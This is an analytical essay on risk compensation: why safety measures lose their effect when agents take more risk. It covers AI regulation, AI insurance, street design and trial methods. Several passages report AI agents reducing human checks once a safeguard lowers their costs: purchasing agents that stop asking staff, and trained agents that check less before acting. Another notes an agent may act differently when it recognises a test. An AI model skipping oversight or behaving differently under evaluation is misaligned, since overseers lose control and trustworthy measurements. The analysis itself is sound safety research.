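A regulator could also limit the danger directly. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk from each company, as estimated by outside assessors, at, for example, 1% a month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both a similar ceiling and a delay of no more than a year.

In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without any safety knowledge, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If all computing power goes into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the work takes about 17 months. Development is allowed to last 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the permitted extra year. If safety research is only half as productive as he assumes, the work takes 34 months, and the regulator has to break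 one of the promises.

One policy that can keep both is to spend all computing power on safety first and then follow the full-speed schedule. Because computing power keeps growing, developers who start the schedule later have some left over for more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which this policy works, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services and get nothing in the first two years.

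A ceiling on monthly hazard resembles Wilde's target level of risk, except that the regulator sets it. When safety research improves, a developer at the ceiling can develop AI faster at the same monthly hazard. If a rule instead fixes how developers divide their computing power, development takes the same time and the improvement lowers the risk. Such a rule is also easier to check, because inspectors can observe how developers use computing power more easily than they can estimate the chance of catastrophe.

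### When a weak rule lowers safety

Developers often sell a general-purpose model to other companies, which adapt it for medicine, customer service or some other use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak safety rule that applies only to the companies adapting the model can make the final product less safe.

A small example built on their equations shows why. A general developer first brings a model to some level of safety, and a specialist then adds more. Each unit of final safety brings in 4 units of revenue, which the two developers split equally. Each developer's cost is the square of the number of units of safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1 unit, so the final safety is 2 and each makes a profit of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

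Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.6, well below its present level. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist will still have to bring the product up to 1.6. The developer then earns 3.2 without spending anything, so it stops working on safety.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
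| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Specialist must reach 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

A strict rule for the specialist raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. The rule in the last row avoids both problems. Each company would like the other to do more, and this rule commits them both, so each earns more than it did without regulation.

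The weak rule crowds out the developer's own safety work. Laufer and colleagues find that this can happen whenever, without the rule, the developer would have invested in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. Suitable standards for both companies reverse the result. The model has only one general developer, so it omits the competition that might push a developer to neglect safety. It also leaves out reputation, which might stop a large developer from selling a model with no safety work.

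### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when competing to develop AI. The study recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, or the two split it if they were level.

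A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything she had earned. The maximum risk, for someone who chose unsafe development in every round, was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Choosing it in half the rounds halved the risk.

If people compensate for risk, they should choose unsafe development more often when the maximum risk is 60% than when it is 90%. The researchers found no significant difference. They also measured players' general willingness to take risks beforehand, and it did not predict their choices.

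The payoffs may explain the lack of response. Over nine rounds, a single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. That choice carries a 10% risk when the maximum risk is 90%, and about a 7% risk when the maximum is 60%. In both cases, the player gives up a guaranteed half of the prize for a very good chance of winning all of it.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other influences they had not planned to test, and the clearest was the rival's last move. When the players were level and a player had just chosen safe development, her odds of switching to unsafe development were almost twice as high if her rival had just chosen it.

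The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, each step behind raised a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour than that falling behind makes them reckless. It also covered only danger to the player herself, whereas an AI accident could harm people outside the race.

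### Whether developers now hold back

A developer without restraint can respond to better safety only by cutting its own precautions. This limit is the best argument that safety work is still a clear gain. In 2024, the single-agent model's author agreed that AI developers were showing little restraint.

For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and that "we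 may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

Fudenberg and Koh recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 for slowing capability work so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon supported the idea.

This evidence is hard to quantify. Most of Mills's sources are anonymous, and some fear that executives will put profits first. A company gives up nothing by saying that it *may* slow down. Companies can also have commercial reasons to keep a model private, and a developer that holds back a release may still use the model heavily itself. Anthropic acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents.

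Developers therefore seem to be holding back substantially on releases but only slightly on training. A method that made a withheld model seem safe could bring it to market within weeks, because the model already exists. The same method would probably speed up training less, because developers seem to be slowing it much less to begin with.

Even so, the case for safety work is fairly strong. In Gan's model, even developers with plenty of room to speed up lose only about a quarter to a third of the safety gain by doing so, and when safety research is weak, they have no reason to wait. The worst result came from a safeguard that made it less dangerous to get ahead of safety research but didn't speed up that research. Before releasing a model because of a new safeguard, a developer should therefore compare the risk of releasing it with the safeguard to the risk of continuing to withhold it.

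## Choosing a safeguard that keeps its effect

A safeguard loses its effect when the people or machines it protects have a reason to take more risk and are free to do so. A designer can often change one of these conditions while introducing the safeguard. Changing one later is harder, because by then some of those people or machines will depend on taking the extra risk.

### Limiting exposure

If a rule keeps exposure from rising by more than a fraction *g*, the offset share cannot exceed (1 − *e*)*g*/*e*. Suppose a flood wall halves the expected damage to each house behind it (*e* = 0.5). If the number of houses then doubles, the benefit disappears. If the council allows only 10% more houses, the offset share is at most 0.1, and nobody has to predict how many people would have wanted to move there.

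The limit also excludes people who would gladly accept the remaining risk for a view of the river. It fails if owners respond in a way the rule does not cover, as they may by putting expensive kitchens on the ground floor. Success can also weaken support for the limit, because after ten dry years builders will argue that the wall is enough. The council should therefore decide at the start what evidence would justify more houses.

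### Protecting what people already do

In the single-agent model, safety work backfired because it made extra capability less risky. A safeguard that helps only at the present level of exposure avoids this problem. For example, automatic brakes that work only up to the speed limit protect people who drive within it and give them no reason to go faster. Similarly, an AI developer can work on the safety of the model its customers already use before working on the safety of a stronger model it is withholding.

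This choice gives up whatever good the new activity would have done. Few people would fly today if engineers had made aircraft safe only for the handful of pilots already flying them. It may also not be possible to limit the safeguard to the existing activity, because a technique for making the public model safer might work on the withheld one. And the choice makes no sense for a safeguard such as naloxone, which is for people already doing the most dangerous version of an activity.

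### Deductibles and experience-rated premiums

Another option is to leave part of the loss with whoever controls the risk. Insurers do this with deductibles, like the one in the safety net example, and with *experience-rated premiums*, which rise after a claim.

Suppose a fire would cost a bakery owner $100,000. The chance of one is 5% a year, or 2% if she spends $900 a year maintaining her ovens. Maintenance prevents $3,000 of expected damage a year, so it is well worth the money. Once she has insurance, though, she gains from maintenance only if she bears part of the loss herself or if it lowers her premium.

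| Policy | Her share of a fire loss | What maintenance saves her per year | Does it pay her to spend $900? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | $0 | $0 | No |
| $10,000 deductible | $10,000 | $300 | No |
| $40,000 deductible | $40,000 | $1,200 | Yes |
| $10,000 deductible, and a premium $6,000 higher for five years after a fire | $40,000 | $1,200 | Yes |
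| $10,000 deductible, and $1,000 off the premium if an inspector approves the ovens | $10,000 | $1,300 | Yes |

The small deductible achieves nothing, and the large one leaves her with much of the loss she wanted to insure against. The experience-rated premium gives her the same incentive as the large deductible but lets her pay most of her share over five years. It fails if she can avoid the increase by changing insurers, and it gives her a reason not to report small fires. Inspection leaves her with the least risk, and the insurer can afford it because maintenance cuts expected claims by $2,700 while the discount costs only $1,000. However, an inspector can reward only the precautions he can see.

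None of this helps if the policyholder cannot prevent the loss. If the danger comes from the building's wiring, a deductible costs the baker money without making a fire less likely, and the landlord should bear that part of the risk.

### Could insurers restrain AI developers?

Insurers could in principle do the same for AI companies. Companies commonly insure against liability, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

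Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard, but only if companies would otherwise take too little care. They might do so because they are *judgment-proof*, meaning that they could not pay for all the damage they might cause. A company with $1 billion has no more to lose from a $50 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one. A premium that reflects the whole risk makes the company pay for some of that danger in advance. Whether it then becomes more careful depends on how well the insurer can judge and influence its conduct. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but it did not fund the study.

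Insurers have a mixed record of reducing harm. In an American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still. Insurance also seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes made companies more careless about small, frequent pollution. Some cyber insurers have reduced lawsuits instead of harm, by hiring lawyers who hide damaging information. Insurers also struggle with harms that appear decades later, such as those from asbestos, and with dangers nobody has thought of.

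Trout concludes that the details of a legal requirement to buy insurance would decide whether it improved AI safety:

| | Weak requirement | Strong requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and users of AI | A few leading developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for them |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
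| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including the company's own subsidiary | A financially strong outside insurer |

Under the weak version, Trout expects insurers to sell limited policies and learn the risk from claims. The strong version would make waiting for claims too dangerous. He hopes it would lead developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own, which would employ specialists to inspect its members. America's nuclear insurer already has engineers who inspect power stations and help set premiums. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), which Trout wrote with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, proposes that such a mutual also enforce standards and review its members' accidents.

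The current insurance market is far from this. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

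Insurers are cautious partly because they rely on most customers not having losses at the same time. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identified the shared use of a few large models as the clearest new problem. A fault in one model could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more optimistic, and argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if the industry coordinates. It still expects catastrophic risks to need special arrangements, possibly including government support.

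Even a strong insurance requirement might do little to slow a race. Trout expects insurers either to refuse to cover such risks or to charge a yearly premium of more than 10% of the maximum payout. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, and a developer whose careful conduct halved the premium would save $100 million. In Gan's model, a developer loses 2.75% of its value if it alone delays by a month, or $2.75 billion for a company worth $100 billion. The discount could pay for better testing or security, but it would be too small to make the delay worthwhile.

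Refusing cover would be a much stronger threat, because a developer could not legally operate without it. But a mutual owned by the developers may hesitate to shut one of them down. It might also keep safety standards low because, as Trout points out, higher standards can increase what an insurer has to pay when courts compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. He therefore prefers *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. No form of liability helps with a disaster that leaves nobody to make a claim.

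### Binding all competitors at once

A rule that applies to all competitors prevents them from using a safeguard's protection to take more risk and get ahead of each other. If a racing series introduces safer cars and also penalises every driver who brakes after a marked point, drivers can no longer gain places by relying on the added protection to brake later. The rule also restricts drivers who would have been careful anyway, and the organisers have to watch every corner.

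A common rule can fail because it does not cover some competitors or because it is too weak. In the example with the general developer and the specialist, a low standard for one company led the other to stop its own safety work. A single operator usually cannot impose a common rule on its rivals, but it can choose safeguards that give it little advantage in a race and ask customers or regulators to demand the same safeguards from everyone.

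### Keeping warnings and near misses visible

A safeguard that quietly corrects mistakes also removes the evidence people need to learn from them. Keeping a record of the mistakes is an easy remedy. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use to report safety problems, partly because insurers cannot price a risk without data on losses.

Users may ignore records and warnings if they see too many. They may also relax if a report emphasises how well protected they were, as players did in the experiment by Köke and colleagues when they learned of surplus protection. A useful report describes what went wrong and what might have followed, without dwelling on how easily the safeguard prevented harm. Experience-rated premiums conflict with this kind of reporting, because people will report fewer near misses if each report costs them money. An insurer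 can reduce this problem by charging for losses and concealed incidents but not for prompt reports.

### Shared space

Some street designers deliberately make danger more noticeable. If drivers take more risks when they feel safe, they may slow down when a street seems less predictable. PJA's *Topic Note Inclusive Transport Strategy* (2018) quotes British guidance that defines *shared space* as a street designed to help pedestrians by "reducing the dominance of motor vehicles" and letting everyone share the space instead of following clearly defined rules. These schemes remove features such as kerbs, road markings, signs and marked crossings, according to TransportXtra's *shared space projects suspended by government*.

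The best case for this approach comes from Melia's review in *The EVIDENCE project*, which found that a broader group of street improvements can reduce traffic speeds, collisions and deaths. That group includes conventional traffic calming, so the result does not show that removing kerbs helps. According to Transport Scotland's *Literature review and key findings*, the evidence is mixed on whether shared space has increased accidents on busy streets. The accident figures may also be too low, since *Accidents by Design*, a 2015 report by Lord Holmes, found that many accidents in these streets went unreported.

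Drivers in shared spaces do not always give way to pedestrians as the designers hope. At a shared space in Ashford, Kent, pedestrians gave way in 72% of their encounters with vehicles, and most people in a street survey said they had felt safer with the old layout. Many took a longer route to avoid the traffic.

The design is hardest on people with sight loss. People sharing a street often make eye contact to settle who goes first. *Shared Space*, an Australian review of safety and amenity, points out that blind and visually impaired pedestrians cannot do this. Removing a kerb can also remove the edge that a blind person follows with a cane. Zoe Courtney of the Royal National Institute of Blind People says in The Developer's *shared space or segregated space* that these schemes often become "no-go areas" for people with sight loss.

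This makes accident counts misleading. If the number of blind visitors to a street fell from 100 a day to 20 and injuries among them halved, a council that counted only injuries would report an improvement, even though each visit had become two and a half times as dangerous.

The British government used its 2018 transport strategy to ask councils to pause shared-space schemes. CIHT's professional review *Creating better streets* (2018) examined several existing schemes, and none had fully succeeded in including everyone, according to Chris Holmes' *The end of the road for shared space*.

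The objections are strong because shared space tries to make drivers careful by exposing other people to danger. This caution may also fade as drivers get used to the street, as it did after Sweden switched sides of the road. Narrow lanes and raised crossings can slow cars while keeping the kerbs and crossings that blind people need. Shared space is easier to defend where traffic is already light and slow, though it has less to improve there.

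### Safeguards that nobody notices

The opposite approach is to hide the safeguard. If people do not know they are safer, they have no reason to take more risks. Evidence from the beams inside car doors supports this idea, and so does the single-agent model when the agent underestimates an improvement.

Other evidence shows that hiding a safeguard is neither necessary nor sufficient to preserve its effect. Seat belts are easy to see, yet most studies of belt laws found little or no response from drivers, while the Snake agents became bolder behind a filter they had no concept of. It matters more whether the safeguard changes the results people experience in ordinary use. Door beams, for example, do nothing until a crash, so drivers can't learn from their effects in everyday driving.

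Some safeguards, possibly including anti-lock brakes, also work badly when users don't understand them. Secrecy therefore makes sense only for safeguards that need no help from users and have no effect users can feel before an accident.

Even when hiding a safeguard would preserve its effect, there are good reasons to tell people about it. A safeguard may cost money, collect data or occasionally do harm, and people cannot consent to it if they do not know it exists. They also cannot take advantage of the extra safety. If they find out somebody hid a safeguard to control their behaviour, they may doubt the next warning from the same source.

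One practical danger is that people can come to depend on a safeguard without knowing it. Suppose a clerk makes 10 typing errors a week, and her company installs software that silently corrects nine out of ten. Because she no longer sees her mistakes, she gradually becomes careless and makes 40 a week. Only four reach the accounts, so the software looks like a success, with an offset share of only one third. But when the company changes suppliers and loses the automatic correction, all 40 get through, and neither the clerk nor her manager knows why.

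A better policy is to disclose the safeguard without advertising it as a reason to take more risks. A carmaker can describe the door beams in the manual and leave them out of its commercials. The clerk's software could correct her errors at once and show her a list of them at the end of the day.

### A fleet of purchasing agents

An operator runs AI agents that order supplies for other companies, its clients. An agent can place an order immediately or ask the operator's staff to check it. The operator wants to add automatic rollback, which cancels wrong orders. These assumptions are invented to make the designs comparable:

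- Assumption A: The agents prepare 1,000 orders a week, each for $200. The chance that an order is wrong is spread evenly from 0 to 20%, and the agents estimate it accurately.
- Assumption B: Asking costs the operator $5 in staff time and always prevents the mistake.
- Assumption C: Without rollback, a wrong order costs $100, all of which the operator pays.
- Assumption D: With rollback, a wrong order costs $50. The operator pays $20 in fees, and the client loses $30 because its supplies arrive late.
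- Assumption E: The operator sets up the agents in whatever way costs it least.

Without rollback, a mistake costs $100 and asking costs $5, so the agents ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. They place 250 orders a week on their own, and an average of 2.5% of these, or 6.25, are wrong, for a weekly loss of $625. Rollback halves the cost of each mistake, so *e* is 50%, and an engineer who expected no change in behaviour would predict a loss of $313.

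But each mistake now costs the operator only $20, so asking saves money only when the chance of a mistake is above 25%. No order carries that much risk, so the agents stop asking. They make 100 mistakes a week, 16 times as many as before. Therefore *g* is 15, and the offset share is 0.5 × 15 / 0.5 = 15.

The operator could instead promise its clients a spending cap of $60,000 a week on unchecked orders, enough for 300 orders. Or it could pay the client a fixed charge for every wrong order, even if rollback has reversed it. The total in the table includes staff time but not the charge, which only moves money from the operator to the client.

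| Design | Unchecked orders | Wrong orders | Loss from mistakes | Loss plus staff time | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rollback | 250 | 6.25 | $625 | $4,375 | |
| Rollback alone | 1,000 | 100 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 15 |
| Rollback and cap, surest orders first | 300 | 9 | $450 | $3,950 | 0.44 |
| Rollback and cap, orders as they come | 300 | 30 | $1,500 | $5,000 | 3.8 |
| Rollback and $30 charge | 500 | 25 | $1,250 | $3,750 | 3 |
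| Rollback and $80 charge | 250 | 6.25 | $313 | $4,063 | 0 |

The cap on unchecked orders works well if the agents can collect a week's orders and send only the ones they are most sure of unchecked. If they have to place orders as they come, they use up the allowance on ordinary orders, a tenth of which are wrong. The cap gives the operator little reason to choose carefully which orders go unchecked.

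The $30 charge has the lowest total cost, despite its offset share of 3. It makes the operator pay for the client's loss, and the extra mistakes cost less than the staff time saved. If the figures are right and the mistakes harm nobody else, it is the best design. The $80 charge makes a mistake as expensive for the operator as it was before rollback, so the agents stay as careful as they were. It costs $313 a week more than the $30 charge, which may be worth paying if wrong orders also harm suppliers or if late supplies could stop a client's production.

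A charge depends on somebody finding the mistakes, and the operator has a reason to hide them. If clients notice only half of the mistakes, an $80 charge costs the operator an average of $40 per mistake. The agents then place 417 unchecked orders and make about 17 mistakes, and the loss rises to $868, which is more than it was before rollback. Clients therefore need to see every order that rollback has reversed.

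The operator can also combine the $80 charge with the $60,000 cap. If clients notice only half of the mistakes, the cap limits the loss to $625, the same as before rollback. If clients notice every mistake, the agents place only 250 unchecked orders, and the cap costs nothing.

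## Testing whether the safeguard worked after agents adapted

The comparison of designs for the purchasing agents assumed that everyone knew how the agents would respond. With a real safeguard, somebody has to find out. Take the delivery company again, whose automatic brakes should cut harm per kilometre by 40%. It could test them as follows:

1. Write down the expected gain with behaviour unchanged. If 1% of vans have an accident each month, the prediction is 0.6%. The company should also decide now what result would change its plans, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.
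2. Record exposure before launch. The company needs several weeks of figures on distance, speed, following distance and phone use. It should start before drivers hear about the brakes, since some may respond to the announcement.
3. Introduce the safeguard in stages. If the company fits the brakes at one depot after another in random order, the depots still waiting show how accidents are changing for other reasons, such as the weather.
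4. Follow exposure and harm separately. An unchanged accident rate could mean that the brakes do nothing or that drivers have used them to go faster.
5. Include harm to outsiders. The company's insurance claims may miss a cyclist who falls while avoiding a van, so it also needs police or hospital records.
6. Repeat the measurement after agents have had time to adjust. For drivers, this might be after a month, six months and two years. For a machine learner, it should be after every further round of training.

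### When people choose their own protection

If the company let drivers volunteer for the brakes, careful drivers might volunteer first and make the brakes look more effective than they are. The early seat-belt studies had a similar problem, because people who wore seat belts already differed from people who didn't.

In insurance, the bias can go either way. People who expect accidents may buy more cover (*adverse selection*), which, like moral hazard, makes accidents more common among the well insured. But cautious people may also buy more cover. *Advantageous Selection, Moral Hazard, and Insurer Sorting on Risk* found no correlation between cover and accidents among American drivers, and concluded that moral hazard had cancelled out the effect of safer drivers choosing more cover.

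*Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Insurance* (Abbring, Chiappori and colleagues, 2005) used the timing of accidents to separate moral hazard from adverse selection. In France, a driver's premium falls by 5% after a period without an accident and rises by 25% after an accident. A driver with a higher premium has more to lose from another accident, so under moral hazard she should drive more carefully after an accident. Bad drivers obscure this pattern because they have more accidents both before and after. The solution is to compare when accidents happened among drivers who had the same number of them.

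Suppose a driver has a 20% chance of an accident each year, and her premium rises after an accident and never falls. If she ignores the premium, her only accident in four years is equally likely to come in the first year or the last, with a chance of 0.2 × 0.8³, or 10.2%, for each. If the higher premium makes her careful enough to halve her risk, the chance that her only accident comes in the first year rises to 0.2 × 0.9³, or 14.6%, while the chance for the last year stays at 10.2%. Among drivers with exactly one accident, moral hazard therefore leads to more early accidents than late ones.

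A related test on 79,684 French contracts found no moral hazard, but only 287 of them had two or more claims in the year, so the data provided little evidence of how drivers behaved after a first claim. *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection in Automobile Insurance* found moral hazard in French data from 1995 to 1997, but reported that this result depended heavily on how the researchers modelled the link between claims and the choice of contract.

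An accident may also frighten a driver into taking more care, whatever happens to her premium. Dutch insurance helps separate this effect from that of the premium because a claim there can strengthen or weaken the incentive to avoid another one, depending on the driver's record, whereas a fright should make any driver more careful. In *Better Safe than Sorry?*, Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil (2008) studied 123,169 Dutch contracts and found fewer claims when drivers had more to lose.

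Part of that response was a change in how drivers claimed rather than how they drove. Drivers could protect their discount by withdrawing a claim within six months, and they did so for 2,463 of 34,491 at-fault claims. An insurer that counted only the remaining claims would have mistaken some of these withdrawals for safer driving.

Another way to avoid the problem is to study people whose protection somebody else chose. In Israel, employers often provide car insurance as a benefit. *Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts* estimated that each $100 cut in what an accident cost the driver raised the chance of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, or about a tenth of the 16.3% average. These data also came from an insurer, so the rise could reflect more claims rather than more accidents.

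Researchers can also follow the same people as their protection changes. Jin and Vasserman (2021) followed American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in *Buying Data from Consumers*. Changes in these drivers' behaviour explained 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and the rest existed before monitoring began. Simply comparing the two groups would have overstated the effect of monitoring by more than half.

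### When the effect changes after launch

Statisticians call a staged introduction in random order a *stepped wedge* trial. The usual analysis assumes that the safeguard reaches its full effect immediately and keeps it. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) proved that this analysis can be badly misleading when the effect changes with time since launch.

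Suppose that four groups of depots get the brakes one period apart, and that half of the variation in the depots' average results comes from lasting differences between them. Let δ₁ be the number of accidents per 1,000 vans that the brakes prevent in the first period after launch, δ₂ the number in the second, and so on. Kenny and colleagues' formula then gives

estimate = 0.9δ₁ + 0.3δ₂ − 0.05δ₃ − 0.15δ₄.

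The later effects count *negatively*, which produces these results:

| Accidents prevented in periods 1 to 4 | True average | Effect in period 4 | Usual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 4.25 |
| 4, 2, 0, −2 | 1 | −2 | 4.5 |

The more the drivers compensate, the more effective the brakes appear. A safeguard that takes time to work can instead seem harmful even when it helps.

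The remedy is to estimate the effect separately for each period since launch and give most weight to the latest. This requires some depots to still be without the brakes long after the first ones got them, so the company should keep the last group waiting as long as it can justify. The analysis must also account for calendar time, because if the brakes help more in icy months, tracking only time since launch can give the wrong answer. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, 2024) shows that confusing the two kinds of time can reverse the sign of the result. *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026) found that when a trial tests two safeguards, wrongly assuming immediate effects could make each look harmful on its own while exaggerating the benefit of combining them.

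How long to wait before testing a safeguard depends on the agents. Newly insured American savings institutions took about five years to become riskier than uninsured ones. Adaptation can also improve a safeguard's results. According to Trailer/Body Builders' *ABS Doesn’t Reduce Fatalities, NHTSA Report Says*, anti-lock brakes raised fatal run-off-road crashes by 28% in their early years, but by only 9% in the long term. Drivers may have learned to use the brakes, since NHTSA based the later figure on years after public campaigns began explaining them.

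AI agents' behavior can change during training even if their safeguards stay the same. The agents in *TAP* (2026) could finish tasks faster by acting without checking first, which caused harm only in the roughly 10% of episodes that were risky. They seldom checked before training, and training on the average reward made them check even less. A safety test run before that training would have been out of date afterward.

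### When the gain falls short for other reasons

A safeguard can fall short of its predicted gain for reasons other than risk compensation, and the same is true of home energy improvements. In *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021) examined more than 9,800 homes in Illinois and found that improvements such as insulation and new furnaces delivered only 51% of the predicted energy savings. People may have heated their homes more once heating became cheaper, which is the energy equivalent of risk compensation, but this was only one possible reason for the gap.

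If residents' extra heating explained the whole gap, the offset share would be 0.49. Christensen and colleagues instead estimated how homes' energy use varied with the outdoor temperature, and found that extra heating explained at most 6% of the gap, for an offset share of about 0.03. Errors in the engineering model explained up to 41%, and differences in workmanship up to 43%. Better predictions and workmanship could therefore have narrowed the gap much more than getting residents to turn down the heating.

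Anti-lock brakes also had a disappointing crash record, but that alone does not prove that drivers compensated by driving less carefully. When NHTSA measured speeds on the road, cars with anti-lock brakes went slightly faster at every site, though the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers may have compensated a little, or in ways other than speed.

### Why an offset is hard to detect

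Accidents are rare, so even large trials contain few of them. If *p* is the average accident rate in two groups of *n* agents, the difference between their observed rates has a variance of about 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, *d* must be about 2.8 times the square root of that variance. Solving for *n* gives roughly

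*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

The company needs about 7,900 vans in each group to detect the expected fall in accidents from 1% to 0.6%. Suppose drivers respond to the brakes by raising their exposure by 25%, so the rate falls only to 0.75%. The company would need about 48,000 vans per group to distinguish 0.75% from 0.6%. One group would also have to consist of drivers who had the brakes but did not change their behaviour, and such a group may not exist.

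The offset can also make the brakes' benefit harder to detect. With 7,900 vans per group, the company would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the fall from 1% to 0.75%. If it missed the fall, it might abandon brakes that prevent a quarter of accidents. If it randomises depots instead of individual vans, it will usually need more vans, because those at the same depot share roads and managers.

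Exposure is much easier to measure because every driver provides data every day. The same formula works for an average if the variance replaces *p*(1 − *p*). If vans cover an average of 200 km a week with a standard deviation of 80 km, the company needs 16 × 80²/50², or 41, vans per group to detect a rise of 25% (50 km).

Jin (2023), in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, used phone sensors to measure how often a ride company's drivers held their phones while driving. Phone use was easy to track, but a trial would have needed tens of millions of trips to show its effect on accidents. After a single text-message warning, phone use fell by a third on the first day and settled at 15% below its original level after a month. By Jin's estimate of how phone use affects accidents, a 15% fall would prevent only about 1% of the average driver's accidents, which is too few for almost any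 trial to detect.

Jin also found that drivers did not change their phone use when they lost some insurance cover. This casts only limited doubt on evidence of moral hazard that relies on claims, because the lost cover was mainly for drivers' own medical bills and for losses that other drivers failed to pay. Phone use is also only one risky behaviour, so a company should track several and estimate how much each adds to the danger.

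### Removing the safeguard

In a *removal test*, researchers take the safeguard away and record what agents do next. If behaviour has not yet readjusted, the test separates the effect of the device from the agents' response. Suppose the accident rate was 1% before the brakes and 0.75% with them, and jumps to 1.25% when the company switches them off. For the same driving, the brakes must be cutting accidents by 1 − 0.75/1.25, or 40%, as the engineers predicted. The drivers' new habits must be raising them by 25%, from 1% to 1.25%.

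Secretly disabling brakes that drivers rely on would be indefensible on real roads. Whenever a failure could do serious harm, the test should be run in a simulator, as when Könighofer and colleagues switched off the filter for their Snake agents.

Removing a real safeguard is more acceptable when little is at stake or when it was always meant to be temporary. In the safety net experiment, Füllbrunn and Neugebauer had 28 students share losses for ten rounds and then bear their own losses. Once they did, they took about as much care as students who had not yet played with a safety net, so their carelessness had not become a habit. The drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study expected their monitoring to end within six months, and they became less safe once it did.

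A removal test cannot show what would have happened if the safeguard had never existed. In the van example, comparing 0.75% with 1.25% suggests that the brakes reduced accidents by 40%, although accidents are only 25% below their level before the launch. Agents may also have permanently lost some of their old caution, as the Haifa parents seemed to after their fine ended.

If accidents do not rise after the safeguard is removed, it may have been useless, or the agents may have become more careful as soon as they heard about the removal. Exposure data can help distinguish these explanations. Testing in a simulator is also limited, because people cannot get hurt in it and an AI agent may behave differently if it recognises the test.

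### When to revise, cap or withdraw

One bad month is weak evidence. A depot with 500 vans and a steady 1% accident rate will have nine or more accidents, instead of the expected five, in about one month out of 15. Patterns that persist across several measurements deserve a response:

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The gain falls short, but exposure has not risen | A weak device, bad installation or misuse | Revise the device or train its users |
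| Reported harm falls, but independent records of harm do not | Agents are reporting less | Revise the reporting rules and audit the reports |
| Exposure keeps rising, but harm is still below its old level | Compensation is still growing | Cap exposure before the gain disappears |
| Outsiders suffer more harm than before launch | Users are taking risks at others' expense | Cap exposure at once, and withdraw the safeguard if that fails |
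| Total harm stays above its old level despite repairs and a cap | The safeguard backfires | Withdraw it |

The company should cap the rise in exposure before accident figures are available. A 67% rise would erase the whole gain from the brakes, so the company could set the cap at 25% and enforce it using distance and speed, which it can measure within weeks.

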